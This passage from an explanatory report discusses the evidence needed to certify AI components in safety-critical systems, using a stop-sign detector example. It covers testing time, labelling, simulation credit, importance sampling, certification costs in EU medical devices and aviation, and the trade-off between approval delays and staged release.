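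A more basic objection is that a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. This limits the plan's usefulness more than its safety, because an unforeseen change still needs a new submission. An unforeseen regression is more dangerous, because the update may pass every test in the plan and the manufacturer may then release it without an outside reviewer seeing the results.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass the test. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, and a team tests ten of them, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. An outside party could hold the test data and record every attempt.

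With these precautions, advance approval seems reasonable for retraining the stop-sign detector on more images from the same domain, provided the team also reviews every newly missed sign. Advance approval is much harder to justify for a move to another country, because engineers first have to find out which new hazards the tests should cover.

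## Why is the evidence slow and costly to collect, and what shortens the work?

Advance approval can save a manufacturer a new submission, but it doesn't make the tests cheaper. No authority or manufacturer seems to have published the full cost of the evidence for an AI component. The nearest figures are for European medical devices in general, most of which contain no AI. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) gives the full cost of certificates, including documents, clinical data and staff time. It also gives the fees of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the European market.

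| Certificate | Average full cost | Average fee |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system, first | €642,000 | €43,000 |
| Quality management system, latest | €883,000 | €49,000 |
| Product, first | €617,000 | €76,000 |
| Product, latest | €386,000 | €68,000 |

Fees make up only about 6% to 18% of the full cost, and most of the rest is the manufacturer's own work. The comparison is rough because the full costs come from 14 to 56 manufacturers per row and the fees come from a separate survey.

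Certifying a medical device is also slow. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, reports that a new device certificate most often takes 13 to 18 months, and about 70% of the answers exceed a year. *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN, attributes 58% of the time to the manufacturer and 42% to the notified body.

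### How long the driving takes

The effect of rare events is the easiest to calculate. To show that the stop-sign detector misses at most 1 sign in 100,000, the team needs to test it on about 300,000 signs without a miss. If a test car passes one stop sign every two miles and drives 240 miles a day (eight hours at 30 miles per hour), the team needs 600,000 miles of driving, which would take ten cars 250 days.

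| Claimed miss rate | Signs needed | Time with ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 110, with the map as a back-up | 330 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 11,000, without the map | 33,000 | 28 days |
| 1 in 100,000, no misses in the test | 300,000 | 250 days |
| 1 in 100,000, one miss in the test | 474,000 | 395 days |

These times assume that the approaches are independent and that every car drives every day. If the cars lost one day in five to repairs, 250 days would become about 310.

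Rare conditions take far longer to test. If 2% of approaches occur in fog, 250 days of driving produces 6,000 foggy approaches, enough to support a miss rate in fog of 1 in 2,000. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 in fog would take the ten cars 34 years.

### Labelling

With 20 usable frames per approach, the cars record 6 million images of stop signs. If a person takes ten seconds to draw and check each box, labelling the images takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. The ten-second figure is an assumption, because good public figures for labelling to a safety standard are lacking.

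The team could draw one box per approach and let software follow the sign through the other frames, which would reduce the work to about 830 hours. But the software is most likely to lose the sign when a branch or glare hides it, and the detector probably makes many of its mistakes in those same frames. A person should therefore check the frames where the software is uncertain.

### What the team can replay for a new model

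A retrained model must be tested again, but this doesn't always require more driving. At 100 images a second, one computer could run the new model on all 6 million existing images in about 17 hours.

| Evidence | Can the team replay it? |
|---|---|
| Missed signs and false detections in recorded images | Yes, if the camera and operating conditions are the same |
| Labels | Yes, unless the new model has to report something that nobody labelled |
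| Braking and steering | No, because a car that brakes earlier would have recorded different images |
| A driver's response to an alert | No, because the new model gives alerts at different times |
| Performance on images the developers have never used | Only until they use the results to improve the model |

Recordings therefore lose value as independent evidence. One compromise is to replace a fifth of the signs before each release, which takes ten cars 50 days. The older recordings can still reveal regressions, but if the developers have studied them, only the 60,000 new signs are fully independent evidence. Those signs alone support a miss rate of just 1 in 20,000.

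### Independent checks, tools and tracing

The best figures for conventional certification work are old. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 300 people who developed or approved software for American aviation under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

| Activity | Rated its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Would do much less, or none, without the rule |
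|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 48% | 30% |
| Structural coverage at level A | 75% | 71% |
| Tracing requirements | At least 55% | About a third at most |
| Tool qualification | 40% | 63% |

These opinions come from a non-random sample and don't measure hours or money, but they suggest that most engineers considered independent checks and tracing worth the cost. Structural coverage analysis was unpopular but can still be useful. Of the 116 people who had found errors through it, 21 had found safety-critical ones.

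For a learned component, independence also means using separate verification data and labelling some of the data twice. No published study seems to measure how much work this adds. In the driving example, having a second team draw all 300,000 boxes would add 830 hours, while checking a random tenth would add 83.

**Tool qualification** means showing that a tool works well enough for engineers to rely on its output. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all of its output. By this rule, the program that counts the stop-sign detector's misses would probably need qualification unless someone recounts them, since a bug could make the count too low. The case for exempting the training software is stronger, provided that the tests of the finished model are thorough enough to count as full verification.

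Among respondents with experience of tool qualification, 44% had used it to find an error in a development tool, and 57% in a verification tool. Most rated its cost as small or negligible. Machine-learning tools may cost more to qualify because they are large and change often, but comparable figures are lacking.

*Management of Evidence for Compliance With Safety Standards* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 fields, including avionics, rail and cars. Their most common evidence was test and analysis results, requirements and design specifications. They mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete and what a change affected. They organised it in text more often than in diagrams, and often judged it with checklists and expert opinion. Industry had adopted few of the techniques that researchers had worked on most.

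Nair and colleagues conclude that so much manual work can be costly and error-prone. This is plausible, but their sample is small and reflects practice before machine learning became common in these systems. A learned component adds datasets, labels and many model versions to what engineers have to trace. In *Evidence Management for Evolutionary Safety Assurance and Certification*, Nair describes assurance and certification as among the most expensive activities in developing safety-critical systems, which is probably true but is not a measurement.

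In the aviation survey, 55% of respondents had updated documents near the end of a project in ways that did not affect the product's safety or maintenance. In most of these cases, the updates delayed approval.

### Suppliers, assessors, standards and liability

**Closed suppliers** can withhold records that an assessor needs. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) argue that confidentiality agreements around Arm's processors limit independent verification, though they are arguing for an openly specified alternative that they propose. Their cost model adds up six items, from analysis of hardware failures to recertification after updates, but has no measured values for any of them, so the cost of closed suppliers remains unknown.

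**Assessors** were scarce when the European device rules took effect, and 112 of 275 contributions to a Commission consultation included complaints about limited capacity and long delays. But Team-NB (2026) reports that its members now have too many technical staff because manufacturers have suspended or postponed applications. In 2025, the number of employed assessors fell by 8% and the number of contractors by 21%. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so the shortage could return if applications recover.

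Incomplete files may now be a bigger cause of delay. According to Team-NB, 65% of medical device files arrive missing at least half of the necessary information, and the notified body can't begin its review until it has the rest.

Despite the surplus, there may be too few assessors who understand AI. The 41 notified bodies in the survey reported only 86 applications for AI devices under the main device regulation, about two each, so many assessors probably get little practice with them.

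**Unsettled standards** cause delay when an applicant has to guess what evidence an authority will accept. Nobody seems to have measured this delay for AI, and ED-324 is still a draft. Even under a finished standard, about 15% of respondents to the aviation survey had done major rework because a new FAA-appointed engineer disagreed with the previous one.

**Fear of liability** might discourage a company from recording a known weakness or sharing test failures, because a court could later use the record against it. This would slow the exchange of evidence between companies, but there seem to be no good measurements of how often companies hold back for this reason. A company can also reduce its legal risk by recording a weakness and fixing it, so fear of liability could, on balance, either discourage or encourage record-keeping.

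### Simulation

A simulator could produce 300,000 approaches to stop signs overnight. This saves road testing only if the assessor gives the results credit, meaning that they count as evidence about real roads. To earn that credit, the team can reproduce real approaches in the simulator and compare the detector's results. If *d* is the share of approaches on which the detector finds the simulated sign but misses the real one, then

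real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + *d*

Suppose the team compares 300 approaches and finds no such disagreement. It can then be 95% confident that *d* is below 1%, which is far too weak to support a claim of 1 miss in 100,000. Showing that *d* is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 real approaches without a disagreement, so the simulator would not have reduced the real-world testing needed.

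Simulation is more useful for predicting quantities such as stopping distance. Twenty real braking tests might show that the simulated distances are accurate to within half a metre. Engineers could then simulate thousands of combinations of speed, load and road surface within the tested range. They can also simulate situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. The main risk is that a team will rely on the simulator in conditions where nobody has checked it against real tests.

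### Testing hard cases more often

In importance sampling, testers deliberately choose more of the inputs on which they expect failures, then correct for this when they calculate the overall rate:

estimated miss rate = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) Op(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

As before, *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 for a miss, and Op(*xᵢ*) is the input's probability in real use. The number of tests is *n*, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the input's probability in the test.

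Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 2,000 in fog, and fog accounts for 2% of real encounters. In ordinary driving, the team would need about a million approaches to see ten misses in fog. If half of its test approaches were foggy, it would need only 40,000. The team would then weight each miss in fog by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each miss in clear weather by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

This finds the weakness 25 times faster, but it doesn't speed up proof of a low overall miss rate by the same factor. The test includes only 20,000 approaches in clear weather. Even if the detector finds every one of those signs, the result only supports a claim that it misses fewer than about 1 in 6,700 signs in clear weather. The team needs other evidence that the detector rarely misses signs in these easier conditions.

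Importance sampling also reduces labelling more than it reduces driving, because a team can't control when fog occurs. The team might record a million ordinary approaches and label only 40,000 of them, half foggy and half clear. The greatest risk is that the test omits a hard condition because nobody thought of it. For example, if the test leaves out signs on temporary stands, weighting the results can't reveal that the detector misses them.

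### Reusing and automating documents

A team can reuse the structure of an earlier safety argument and concentrate on the new evidence. Hayhurst and colleagues found that the reported cost of independent checks fell as respondents' experience with DO-178B increased, which is some indirect evidence that repetition saves money. But reuse can carry an old assumption, such as that the lens is clean, into a system where it is false.

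Developers can also generate evidence as part of their normal work. The notebook method that Jöckel and colleagues used to find wrong labels provides templates for other checks and can send each result to the tool that holds the wider safety case. This should save much of the manual tracing, though Jöckel and colleagues do not measure the time saved.

A notebook can rerun a test automatically, but a person still has to decide whether the result supports the claim. If a data scientist reruns the test on a new model but keeps the old written conclusion, the record will look current even if the conclusion is wrong.

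Language models can draft documents and suggest which test supports which requirement. Andreasyan and colleagues propose connecting a model to a database that links each requirement to its implementation, tests, evidence and clause in the standard. The database is meant to limit invented facts and links, which they consider unacceptable in certification. They leave experimental validation to future work.

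Current models can probably do much of the routine drafting, which makes checking the bottleneck. Suppose a safety case has 4,000 links and the model gets 99% of them right. A reviewer who checks 300 at random will find about three of the 40 wrong links, which is enough to estimate the error rate but leaves about 37 errors in the case. It is better for ordinary software to check everything it can, such as whether a cited test exists and used the right model version. People can then read the links that support the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong.

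### Less work where the risk is lower

Aviation already matches the amount of assurance work to the severity of a failure, using the levels in DO-178C. Rough estimates for projects under its predecessor, DO-178B, are that a developer produces 15 to 40 lines of code a day at level C and 25 to 64 at the less strict level D, so the same program would take about 1.6 times as long at level C.

This is probably the safest way to save effort, provided the risk assessment is right. If engineers underestimate a hazard, they will collect too little evidence about it. Redesigning the system is more reliable than arguing for a lower rating. In the driving example, adding a map shortens the test from 28 days to less than one day, although the team then needs evidence about the map.

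Authorities could also spend less time on companies with a good record. *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that Team-NB proposed fewer and shorter audits for manufacturers that have already passed several. However, a company's record with conventional devices is weak evidence about its first AI device.

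### Whether the burden does more harm than good

The argument against demanding so much evidence is that delay can also hurt people. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal to simplify the device rules, argues that weaknesses in the rules harm patients by limiting the supply of devices and hindering innovation. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, cites a study for the Commission which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. The Commission's evaluation reports that almost 60% of health professionals had faced shortages in the past three years.

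The same evaluation concludes that nobody can yet credibly separate the rules' effect on supply from the effects of other causes, such as disrupted supply chains, so these figures do not show how much harm the rules cause. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give notice of supply interruptions that could seriously affect patients. They had sent about 40 notices, roughly a third of which concerned devices with no alternative.

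There is also strong evidence that weak checks cause harm:

- The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants for years with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material that its notified body had approved. Thousands of women suffered harm. This was deception by the manufacturer, but weak oversight let it continue.
- Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. The European Commission connects these safety problems partly with insufficient clinical data.
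- In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

More of the usual evidence would not necessarily have prevented such failures. In the aviation survey, 28% of respondents had worked on a system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an official safety order, even though the software complied with DO-178B. Of the 146 causes they named, 69 concerned requirements and 35 concerned coding. Extra effort is therefore probably better spent looking for missing requirements than producing more documents about the code.

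The disagreement depends mainly on whether the new system is safer than what it replaces, which is uncertain until someone collects the evidence. Waymo's figures imply about 620 fewer injury crashes per 200 million miles than human drivers would have, and its fleet now drives roughly that far in a year. Delaying such a fleet for a year would forgo that reduction. But a fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers would cause about 760 additional injury crashes over the same distance. If these were the only two possibilities, releasing the whole fleet at once would reduce expected injury crashes only if the chance of getting the safer fleet was above 55%.

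A gradual release improves these odds. If the company began with 1% of the fleet, the dangerous version would cause about eight additional injury crashes in a year instead of 760. It would have about 15 injury crashes in total, compared with one or two for the safer version, so the company could tell which version it had and stop the release if it was the dangerous one.

This works for cars because many of their failures are frequent, visible and limited in scale. It is much less suitable for an aircraft function whose first failure could kill hundreds of people, or for an implant whose harm may take years to appear. For these, most of the evidence has to come before release, even if that delays a product that turns out to be safe.
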